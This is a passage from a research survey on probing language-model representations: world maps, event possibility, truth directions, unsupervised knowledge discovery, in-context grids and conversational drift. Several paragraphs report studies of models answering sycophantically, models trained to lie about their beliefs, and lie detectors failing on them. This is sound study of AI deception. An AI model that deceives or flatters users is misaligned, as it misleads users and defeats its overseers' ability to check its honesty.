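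*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, but these tasks have known weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves the control task for every word it has seen. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe.

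The probes on Llama-2 were tested on names they had not seen in training, so memorising names would not have helped them. The more serious risk is that they learned where each country is. A suitable control task would move every country to a random position on the globe while keeping its cities together. If a probe could place unseen cities about as accurately on this scrambled map as on the real one, the layout of the original map might have come from the probe.

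Another option is to avoid training a probe. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, applied simple projections to the vectors that embedding models output and recovered chronological and spatial structure, which therefore cannot have come from a trained probe. But the information in the vectors could still be only a record of which words occur together, and neither approach tests for that.

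### The same analysis with static word embeddings

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this possibility. He kept the datasets of world places and historical figures, with their original division into training and test items, but replaced Llama-2's activations with static word embeddings. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, so nothing processed the name in context. For coordinates, three standard sets of embeddings reached an *R*² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with the published 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2. For year of death, they reached 0.42 to 0.57, compared with 0.79 to 0.84.

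Word vectors can do this because neighbouring places share languages, climates and institutions, and people who lived at the same time appear in texts about the same events. To find which words contributed, Barenholtz looked for those whose vectors were more similar to the vectors of place names further east or west. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western ones to American universities such as UCLA and Purdue, though none of these words states a location.

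Llama-2 still did much better. When Barenholtz averaged the model's own input vectors over all the tokens in a name, the scores were only about as good as those of the static embeddings (0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death), so most of the improvement comes from processing the name in context rather than from better word vectors.

### Sorting into countries and ordering within them

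Barenholtz then asked what the extra accuracy consists of. A predictor given only a place's true country, which always guesses that country's average coordinates, has an *R*² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than Llama-2. For historical figures, a predictor given only the century has an *R*² that rounds to 1.00, because the dates span nearly 2,800 years and differences within a century account for very little of the variation. A high *R*² on these datasets therefore requires very little information about where places lie within a country or the order in which people died within a century.

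To measure that finer knowledge, Barenholtz subtracted each group's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated what was left. Within countries, the correlation for latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B, 0.20 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.06 for GloVe, one of the sets of static embeddings. Within centuries, none of the correlations exceeded 0.12. He concludes that the language models' advantage lies mostly in predicting the right country or century, which one would also expect from a richer record of word associations.

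Another of his experiments suggests that Llama-2's activations contain more information about positions within countries than these figures imply. He removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from a place's country. The overall *R*² fell to about zero, as expected, but a new probe trained on the remainder ordered places within their countries better than the original one, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude (up from 0.35 and 0.23). A likely reason is that the original probe was trained to minimise total error, which depends almost entirely on getting the country right, and this made it less accurate within countries. Also removing what a linear map could predict from averaged static word vectors lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. Most of Llama-2's information about position within a country therefore cannot be linearly predicted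 from the country or from those word vectors.

### Missing continents and missing periods

When test places are chosen at random, the probe has always been trained on other places in the same countries. Barenholtz also left one continent at a time out of training, and every representation he tested then did worse than guessing the average, with *R*² below zero. For Llama-2, the typical error in longitude was 152° with the Americas left out, compared with 8° when the test places were chosen at random from all continents.

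The results for missing periods were less extreme. Llama-2 reached 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while the static embeddings stayed below zero. Llama-2's typical error was between 97 and 133 years for the three middle periods, which had both earlier and later training examples, but 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest. So the probes were least accurate for dates outside the range of their training data.

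These results limit the claim that the maps are independent of the data used to extract them, because a probe trained on some continents does not give usable coordinates for a continent left out of its training data. This could be because the model has no single map of the world, or because its map is not laid out in straight lines of latitude and longitude that a linear probe could extend.

### Vectors for particular places and people

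An average of word vectors represents many names poorly. For "London, Ontario", it mixes a Canadian province with the capital of the United Kingdom. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has one static vector for each Wikipedia article, learned from the words around links to that article and from the articles it is linked with. The table covers the test items that have such a vector.

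| Representation | Places: *R*², latitude / longitude | Places: median error | Figures: *R*² | Figures: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
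| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors matched Pythia's *R*² on places, and their *R*² on year of death was statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's. Much of what the language models add may therefore be identifying which place or person a name refers to. However, Pythia's typical error on places was less than half that of the article vectors. *R*² can hide this difference because it depends heavily on the largest errors.

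The comparison also favours the static vectors in some ways. Each vector is already matched to the right entity, while a language model has to infer the entity from its name. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, from which Gurnee and Tegmark drew the places. Barenholtz calls the result an existence proof that word associations are enough to produce most of the probe's score once the entity is known.

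He does not conclude that language models have no world model. His baseline tests only what a probe can read, so it has no bearing on evidence from interventions or behaviour, including the time neuron in Llama-2 and the edited boards in Othello. The same limit applies to his reanalysis of claims about pain and emotions, since the studies that made those claims also reported effects on models' behaviour. The largest model he tested has seven billion weights, and larger ones may have more detailed maps. He recommends that researchers report any probe's score next to the score of static embeddings on the same items, and say whether the difference is finer sorting or a different kind of structure.

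### Likely, unlikely and impossible events

The names of places and people can have associations, but it is harder to see how a fixed list of associations could determine whether an event is possible. Lepori, Hu and colleagues studied this in *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), using sets of sentences from *Shades of Zero* (2025) that differ only in their endings. For example, chilling a drink using ice is probable, using snow is improbable, using fire is impossible, and using yesterday is inconceivable.

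Lepori and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction for each pair of categories, such as from improbable to impossible, using the activations at the final full stop of each sentence. To classify a new pair of sentences, they checked which one's activations lay further along the direction. They then applied the directions to sentences from other studies, including some about events that are impossible for biological rather than physical reasons, such as someone being born with wings.

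In models with at least two billion weights, the directions classified these sentences at least as well as the probability that the model assigned to each sentence. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* reports roughly 85% accuracy in distinguishing improbable from impossible events. The directions also predicted where people disagree. A simple predictor based on Gemma-2-9B's activations put the probability that someone could stay awake at 0.94 for five hours, 0.67 for five days and 0.25 for five years. The shares of people who called these events possible were 100%, 53% and 5%. The same kind of predictor based on sentence probabilities gave about 0.6 for all three.

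Lepori and colleagues did not run a static baseline, but its results are partly predictable. The score of an averaged vector along any direction is the average of its words' scores, so if two sentences of equal length differ only in their last word, which one scores higher depends only on those last words. If the baseline correctly ranked "snow" above "fire" for chilling a drink, it would also rank "snow" above "fire" for boiling one, which would be wrong.

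Fixed scores would be better at detecting nonsense. The inconceivable endings include "yesterday", "applause" and "a sigh", which are all abstract, and a word vector could easily encode abstractness. Consistent with this, the direction from impossible to inconceivable correlated with people's ratings of how easy a sentence is to picture. Static embeddings could therefore undermine this part of the result.

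The baseline cannot explain the results on one group of test sentences. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, so their averaged vectors are identical and the baseline could only guess. The directions from the language models reliably distinguished such pairs. However, these pairs test only whether a model can distinguish sense from nonsense, not unlikely events from impossible ones. Ordinary sentence probabilities also did well on them, so a model might succeed just by having learned that "bought" usually follows a word for a person.

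Lepori told Brown University that the models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". The evidence goes beyond associations between single words, but it doesn't establish that the models represent the constraints themselves, such as the fact that fire heats things. A direction could also summarise many separate regularities about which events people describe. There is some evidence that the models use these directions. When Lepori and colleagues added the direction for impossible events to Gemma-2-2B's activations, the model's suggestions for what someone might feed a child with changed from items such as "spoon" to items such as "song". They describe this evidence as preliminary, and many of the steered completions missed the intended category.

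### Is structure from word statistics a rival to a world model?

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how learning which words go together can produce maps and timelines. Their explanation gives a reason to doubt that this kind of learning is really an alternative to learning about the world, although Barenholtz's results could suggest a choice between the two.

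Their theory starts from how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict. For the months of the year, this depends almost entirely on how far apart the months are: March and April have about the same relation as August and September. Karkada and colleagues prove that embeddings learned from statistics with this symmetry consist of waves. The two strongest components for month *m* are proportional to

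cos(2π*m*/12) and sin(2π*m*/12),

which places the twelve months evenly around a circle in calendar order. Years, which do not repeat, form an open curve. The theory predicts a similar pattern for places, and for US states it agreed well with both word embeddings and the activations of language models.

The symmetry has a cause outside the text. Suppose that each word *i* has a season *t*ᵢ in which it is most common, as "ski" does in winter, and that words occur independently of one another once the season is fixed. Averaging over the year then gives

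*P*(*i*, *j*) = *P*(*i*) *P*(*j*) [1 + *K*(*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ)],

where *K* depends only on the time between the two words' seasons. The season never appears in the text as a number, but it affects how often thousands of words occur together. Karkada and colleagues tested this by deleting from the statistics of English Wikipedia every case in which two months occurred together. The embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the right order (leaving out "May", which has other meanings). Adding just a few strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the order, but adding number words was not.

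The embeddings therefore stored both which months appear together and a hidden variable, the time of year, recovered from its many effects. Because a simple function of the vectors gives the time of year, the embeddings come close to meeting the definition of a world model. On this account, learning word statistics is one way to acquire a world model, at least the limited kind that represents states but not how they change.

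Li and colleagues doubt that the maps in Llama-2 are *learned* in their sense, because word statistics already contain such structure. That objection seems right for a network whose input is a table of word counts. But a language model reading "Los Angeles" receives only a few tokens, which contain no information about how often other words occur near that name. The model has that information because training on text stored it in the weights. Static embeddings are also learned from text, so the baseline shows that a very simple learner can acquire much of the map. This undermines the claim that a large network must have done something more sophisticated, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that the network has a map.

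The theory may also explain why linear probes fail on continents missing from their training data. If the vectors are made of waves, a linear probe has to add several waves together to approximate a straight line of longitude. The sum can fit the continents the probe was trained on, but it need not stay straight beyond them. If so, the model could have an orderly map even though linear probes cannot extend it to the missing continents.

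Structure inherited from word statistics may depend less on details of the training data than one might expect. British spelling helps locate eastern places only because of a convention that could have been different. But when Barenholtz removed the directions associated with 68 country names from the static embeddings, *R*² for latitude fell only from 0.47 to about 0.37. Many other cues remain, and most exist because of where places are. If so, two large collections of text could share few sentences and still lead to similar maps.

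The two explanations predict different results where text and the world disagree, as in Williams's example of Sydney and Canberra. Barenholtz likewise calls for items whose location or date differs from what their names would suggest. A representation built only from associations should follow the common wording. Language models, unlike fixed vectors, can also use the rest of the text to decide what a word refers to. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the model's representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer. Their theory does not yet explain this, because it covers only the vectors that words have before context is taken into account.

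## Whether a probe trained on one dataset works on another

The probes for latitude and longitude failed on continents that were missing from the data used to fit them. Researchers can test any probe this way, by fitting it on one dataset and checking it on another of a different kind. The probe should still work if it reads a variable that the model computes for both datasets, but fail if it relies on a pattern found only in the first, such as true sentences being shorter than false ones.

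Most of this research is about truth, which suits the test well because true statements can have little else in common. "Scandium has the atomic number 21" and "Tripoli is a city in Libya" share almost no words, but both are true, and adding "not" to either makes it false.

### New topics and negated sentences

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argue that a language model needs to represent truth to predict text. For example, a false statement such as "The sun orbits the Earth" is more likely than a true one to be followed by a correction. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and companies. They trained a small neural network to classify the statements from a model's activations, each time training on five topics and testing on the sixth. For OPT-6.7b, a model from Meta, the average accuracy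 at the best layer was 71%, ranging from 61% on animals to 81% on cities. For Llama-2-7B, the average was 83%. The same kind of classifier scored only 54% when it used sentence vectors from BERT, an older language model.

The topics differed, but the statements were nearly all short and affirmative. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA-30B with similar results and then tested the probes on negated statements. At one late layer, accuracy fell from 82% on scientific facts to 37% on their negations, and from 77% on statements about companies to 46%. Accuracy well below 50% means the probe tended to classify a statement and its negation the same way. They then added the affirmative versions of the test statements to the probes' training data, along with negated statements from another topic. This raised accuracy on the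 negations only to 57% and 63%.

They also doubt that better data could fully solve the problem. People can reliably label only clear, uncontroversial statements, and among those, the true statements are nearly the same ones that are commonly believed and easy to verify online. A probe that detected either of those properties instead of truth would therefore pass most tests researchers can build.

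### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations for both and subtracts the average "Yes" activation from one and the average "No" activation from the other, which should remove the difference between the two words themselves. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

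[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises uncertainty between the two answers. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. Giving both 0.5 produces a loss of 0.25, and giving both 0.9 produces a loss of 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. CCS answers the question using the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which is 0.85 in the first example.

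Burns and colleagues found that CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. CCS also seemed to transfer, since probes fitted only to Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on other tasks, including questions about stories and common sense. When misleading examples in the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, the accuracy of CCS stayed above 82%. Burns and colleagues suggest that models may have a representation of truth that does not depend on the task.

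However, the loss does not depend on which answer is right. If the probe had given "Yes" 0.2 and "No" 0.9, the loss would still have been 0.05. Swapping the two numbers for half the questions, chosen by any rule, would not change the total either. More generally, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe reports that property and has the lowest possible loss. The proof does not show that a linear probe can do this or that training would find such a probe, so they also ran experiments.

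In one, they asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, about the sentiment of film reviews, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. CCS then classified the reviews no better than chance, and many of its probes instead identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt stated whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive. CCS and two simpler methods that also use no labels now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. (Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched.)

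The methods seem to find whatever difference is most prominent in the activations. Subtracting the averages removes one prominent difference, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent one may not be knowledge. Levinstein and Herrmann found that subtraction can fail to remove even the first difference. On statements paired with their negations, CCS was right only 50% to 57% of the time. At the last layer it gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had mostly learned to detect negation.

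These failures don't show that the models lacked the information. Probes trained with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, so the sentiment of the reviews was still readable when CCS missed it.

### Truth probes that transfer

Marks and Tegmark (*The Geometry of Truth*, 2023) obtained much better transfer by controlling the data used to train the probes. They wrote simple, unambiguous statements in fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and paired many of the datasets with sets of opposite statements. In the 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another were more than 95% accurate at classifying statements about Spanish-English translations as true or false.

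Including both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements matters because the same pair of numbers makes one true and the other false. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a predictor trained on the wording of "larger than" statements, without access to a language model, got every "smaller than" statement wrong. The difference-of-means probe fitted to the same "larger than" statements was right on 7% of the "smaller than" statements for the 13B model and 55% for the 70B model. For the 13B model, the probe had evidently learned something much closer to the order of the numbers than to truth.

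Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes were detecting plausibility rather than truth. For negated statements about cities, truth had a correlation of −0.63 with the probability Llama-2-70B assigned to the text, because the model assigns a high probability to "France", a false completion, after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets with such negative correlations, so plausibility cannot explain why the truth probes transferred well.

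They then edited activations with the directions they had found. The model had to label a statement about a Spanish translation TRUE or FALSE. Adding the truth direction to the activations for a false statement should make the model treat it as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13B model, a difference-of-means direction from affirmative and negated statements about cities scored 0.85 for this edit and 0.97 for the reverse edit, which makes the model treat true statements as false. The direction from logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified the Spanish statements about as accurately.

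This is evidence that a direction found with one dataset affects how the model processes another, but it is weaker evidence that the direction represents truth. A direction found with likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same experiment, and truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish statements. An intervention on negated statements, where truth and text probability diverge, would have been a better test.

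### A second direction for negated statements

In 2024 Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation for the failures on negation, in which truth occupies two dimensions instead of one. Suppose that a model stores whether a statement is true as +*g* or −*g* along a direction **G**. Along a perpendicular direction **P**, it stores as +*p* or −*p* whether the statement would be true without the word "not". For affirmative statements the two always agree, so the difference-of-means direction is

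2*g***G** + 2*p***P**.

A true negated statement such as "Paris is not in Australia" has the activation *g***G** − *p***P**, and the probe's reading is 2(*g*² − *p*²). The probe therefore works on negated statements if *g* is larger than *p*, reverses true and false if *p* is larger, and gives no information if they are equal. If the extraction data contains equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the **P** parts cancel and only **G** remains. This would explain why Marks and Tegmark's probes improved when trained on statements together with their opposites.

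Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured the two directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They scored their probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false statement gets a higher reading than every true one. Probes fitted to affirmative statements were nearly perfect on other affirmative statements from layer 4, but scored close to 0 on negated ones between layers 4 and 10. At layer 7, **P** accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and **G** for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. In the middle layers **G** became dominant, and probes fitted to affirmative statements also worked on negated ones.

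Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing, which fits the calculation above. A probe's failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence about the model as a whole. But choosing a better layer did not solve the problem for every task. Probes could detect whether an equation is correct, or whether exactly two cities on a list of five are in Germany, only from later layers, and the probes for these tasks converged less on a stable direction over successive layers.

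### Transfer in recent studies

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained and tested on the same kind had an AUROC above 0.95, and a probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. All of these probes failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One was sycophancy, where the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

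In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. With these labels, a probe that detected only literal truth should score near 0, and one that detected only whether the model did what the user expected should score near 1. A score near 0.5 suggests that the probes detect a mixture of the two, or that the instruction changed the representation itself, so the result is hard to interpret as a failure to detect truth.

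The sycophancy result depends partly on training. Probes fitted to four of the five kinds of truth had an AUROC on sycophancy of 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version. The base version had learned only to predict text. The chat version's further training apparently moved the representation of sycophantic answers away from the others.

Lies that developers train into a model are even harder to detect. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) evaluated lie detectors on 31 models with two billion to a trillion weights. When prompts told the models to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning stayed accurate, at 82%, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to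 verify what the models believed.

Related probes predict whether a model's own answer is correct. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), such probes transferred well between GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and OlympiadBench, a much harder set. Transfer between general question sets has been less reliable. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) suspected that ordinary probes rely on features of the answers, such as their length. They appended "True" or "False" to each answer and trained a probe to detect whether the appended word was right. Every answer appeared equally often with each word, so the answer's length or style alone could not show which word was right.

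Their nonlinear probes were trained only on trivia questions from TriviaQA, using three models with two to three billion weights. These probes had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. Ordinary probes did better on TriviaQA itself in two of the three models, but the nonlinear probes scored higher in five of the six transfer tests. On PopQA with Gemma-2-2B, for example, the nonlinear probe scored 0.65 and the ordinary probe 0.54. These results are what one would expect if ordinary probes rely on shortcuts, but the two kinds of probe also read from different tokens.

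Bhandari and colleagues also conclude that a linear probe misses part of the signal, because nonlinear probes usually did better. Their labels may have caused this difference. The probe has to predict whether the appended word matches the correctness of the answer. As with black discs in Othello, a linear probe cannot compute this match from two separately stored values. The models could therefore store correctness along a single direction and still produce this result.

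### Whether a question has an answer

The same problem arises for features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, 2025) looked for a representation of answerability, which is whether the model has the information needed to answer a question. They used 2,000 passages with questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, to find the most predictive individual SAE features in Gemma 2 and to fit linear probes on the residual stream. They then tested both on yes-or-no questions, equations with undefined variables, and questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities.

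Heindrich and colleagues found that, within SQuAD, linear probes were about 90% accurate and the best sparse autoencoder (SAE) features about 80%. At layer 31, the probe and several SAE features also did well on the equation dataset. The probe did badly on the celebrity dataset, while a few of the features did fairly well. The features found with SQuAD did poorly on the yes-or-no questions. When the researchers started from the yes-or-no questions instead, transfer could become much worse. Combining several features improved accuracy within SQuAD, but the combinations transferred no better than the best single feature.

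Linear probes fitted to different samples of SQuAD were very similar to one another, but this similarity does not show whether a probe fitted to SQuAD would work on other datasets.

At layer 20, the dictionary contained good features for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but they were not the features that the search on SQuAD had selected. The model may have separate signals for "the passage does not mention this", "this variable has no value" and "this person is unfamiliar". It may also have a general signal that neither method found. (The dictionary itself may also depend on the data used to train the SAE.)

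### What a failed transfer can mean

A probe may fail on new data because the model has no general variable for the property. It may also fail because it combined a general variable with something specific to the dataset it was trained on, as the calculation with **G** and **P** illustrates. Ying and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating failed transfer as evidence that models represent truth separately in each domain.

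If a probe fails on a dataset, researchers can fit a new one to that dataset. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) did this with probes for whether an answer is correct. Probes fitted to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, where 0.5 is chance. New probes fitted to each of those datasets scored between 0.61 and 0.96. The information was therefore present, but these results do not show whether the model stores it in one form or several.

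Training one probe on all the datasets together is more informative, but the probe can work on every dataset even if the model has no general truth variable. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their domains worked well in each one, including both kinds of lying, and they take this as proof that general directions exist. But suppose a model has seven truth directions, one for each of seven domains, all perpendicular to one another and each active only in its own domain. The sum of these directions would classify statements correctly in all seven domains.

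A probe that found a general variable should work on an eighth domain left out of the fitting, while one that summed seven narrow directions should do no better than chance there. Fitting a probe to several varied datasets and testing it on another can therefore help distinguish the two possibilities. *The Confidence Manifold* reports such a test. Fitting to three datasets instead of TruthfulQA alone raised the score on a fourth by 23 to 42 percentage points in Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and a three-billion-weight Llama model, but by at most about 5 points in the GPT-2 family. The newer models seem to have a shared variable that a single dataset was too narrow to isolate, while the older ones may have only separate signals.

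A model can hold narrower variables alongside a shared one. Ying and colleagues removed from the activations the directions that worked across domains, then fitted new probes to what was left. These probes were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others. They then added directions of both kinds to Llama-3.1-8B's activations while it answered factual questions. Most of the narrow directions slightly increased the model's preference for the correct answer, and the general one slightly reduced it.

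Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be only a sum of narrow directions that the model uses separately. The comparison also put the general direction at a disadvantage, because the researchers had fitted it partly to sycophancy but tested it only on facts. Repeating the intervention in a domain not used for fitting would help to distinguish between these explanations.

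## Whether representations stay the same as the context changes

When a truth probe fails on a new dataset, the cause may be the different statements rather than a change in how the model represents truth. A more controlled test keeps the model and the concept the same and changes only the preceding text. The activations will inevitably change somewhat, since a good predictor has to take new text into account, so the test checks whether a direction in activation space still represents the same concept.

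### A grid of words learned from the prompt

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of words produced by a random walk on the grid, so each word was a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before. The prompt did not mention the grid, and the model had to continue the list with a neighbour of the last word.

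At each stage of the walk, the researchers averaged each word's activations over the last 50 tokens, which gave one vector **h** per word. They then computed the Dirichlet energy,

*E* = Σ ‖**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ‖²,

where the sum covers all pairs of words that are neighbours on the grid. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. (It would be zero if every word had the same vector, but the words stayed distinct.)

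As the walk grew longer, the energy fell. By 1,400 tokens, the vectors at layer 26 formed a recognisable grid when plotted along their first two principal components, the directions in which they varied most. The probability the model gave to valid next words rose slowly and then steeply, and the energy reached its minimum shortly before the steep rise. The shift from slow to steep came later for larger grids, following a power law. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a 6-by-6 grid, where early in the walk a model scored neighbours and non-neighbours about equally.

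Park and colleagues also put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order. Language models already represent the days as a circle in calendar order, and this circle remained in the first two principal components, while the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. The context eventually shifted the model's predictions from calendar order to the scrambled order, but it did not erase the calendar circle.

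### Rearrangement or copying

The grid may be a by-product of a simpler process. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, points out that the model can solve the task by copying. Only neighbours follow each other, so once "bird" has followed "apple", it is always a valid next word after "apple". Transformers can do this copying with a well-known mechanism, the induction circuit. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each position, and induction heads use that information to find what followed the current word earlier.

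Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads reduced accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced it to 0.30. Accuracy stayed at about 0.85 when 32 random heads were switched off. The grid remained without the induction heads but disappeared without the previous-token heads.

Arditi proposes that the grid arises because previous-token heads mix each word's vector with that of a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's vector becomes its original vector plus the average of its neighbours' vectors. When Arditi applied this step once to 16 random vectors, a plot of the results showed the grid. If this is right, the model keeps its code for "apple" and adds traces of the preceding words, which the researchers' averaging turned into a map. The explanation is incomplete, though, because previous-token heads work from the start of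 the prompt and the grid becomes clear only much later.

Park and colleagues found some evidence that the model uses the map. When they changed three principal components of a word's activation to match those of a second word, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the second word 68% of the time, compared with 17% without the edit. However, the edit also makes the first word's activation more like the second's, so an induction circuit might produce the same effect.

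Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying and inference about structure work together. They alternated between walks on a grid and on a ring that used the same 16 words, and found both layouts in perpendicular subspaces. In a separate test, they inserted the final activation from a grid prompt into a ring prompt that ended in the same word. In late layers, this almost fully transferred the preference for grid neighbours, including pairs of words that never appeared together in the ring prompt. But those pairs may have appeared together in the grid prompt, so the inserted activation could contain a prediction copied from there.

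An intervention using the average difference between grid and ring contexts is harder to explain in this way. It recovered 45% of the difference in preference between the two contexts, while random directions had almost no effect. But the intervention had much less effect on the pairs that the ring prompt had not shown. The model therefore seems to represent something about which graph is in the context, but the evidence that it uses a full map is weak.

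### Representations that the model cannot put to use

A model with a usable map should be able to answer questions about it other than which word comes next. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this on three sizes of Gemma 3 and on OLMo-2-13B in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They first reproduced the rearrangement on grids and straight lines of words, then asked for the next word in two ways. The models reliably continued the walk with a valid word when it was part of their own unfinished reply, but often failed when it was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens between it and the answer. The grid was at least as clear in the activations in the second case, so the models had formed the representation but did not reliably use it.

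In the second experiment, *adaptive world modeling*, the prompt followed the walk with up to ten examples of a rule, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. If one column of the grid reads "city", "lamp", "wing" from top to bottom, then under the rule "two steps down" the right answer for "city" is "wing". The walk never shows "city" and "wing" next to each other, so copying cannot produce the answer.

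All the open models did poorly, with best results of about 40% on the 4-by-4 grid. Even that overstates their success for one-step rules, because guessing among the neighbours seen in the walk gives 33%. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some models exceeded 75% on the same grid, so they could learn the rule from examples. The grid was also less clear in the activations for words in the examples than for the same words in the walk. Longer walks did not help.

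Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no errors when the prompt gave the coordinates, and they could usually recognise that a walk came from a grid. Telling the models the grid's size improved their results but did not make them perfect. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Nobody outside the companies can read the models' activations, so the experiment cannot show whether they represented the grid internally but failed to use it.

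### Facts that change sides during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied representations of truth and ethics in dialogue, a more usual kind of text than random walks. They mainly used the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3. They appended "Yes" or "No" to each question and fitted linear probes to the activations on that word. They then measured the margin, which is the probe's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one, summed over the questions. A negative margin means that the probe scored the wrong answers as more factual than the correct ones overall.

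The researchers began with a conversation in which the user declares that it is "opposite day" and asks for reversed answers. After two example questions, the margins for both factuality and ethics became negative. The probes might have been detecting the answer that the situation called for, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore fitted new factuality probes to ordinary and opposite-day prompts together, so that the probes had to identify the true answer in both.

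Even these probes reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it talks about chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end, the margin for questions about the topic was negative, while the margin for general science questions had changed little. The model's own answers followed a similar pattern:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
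|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
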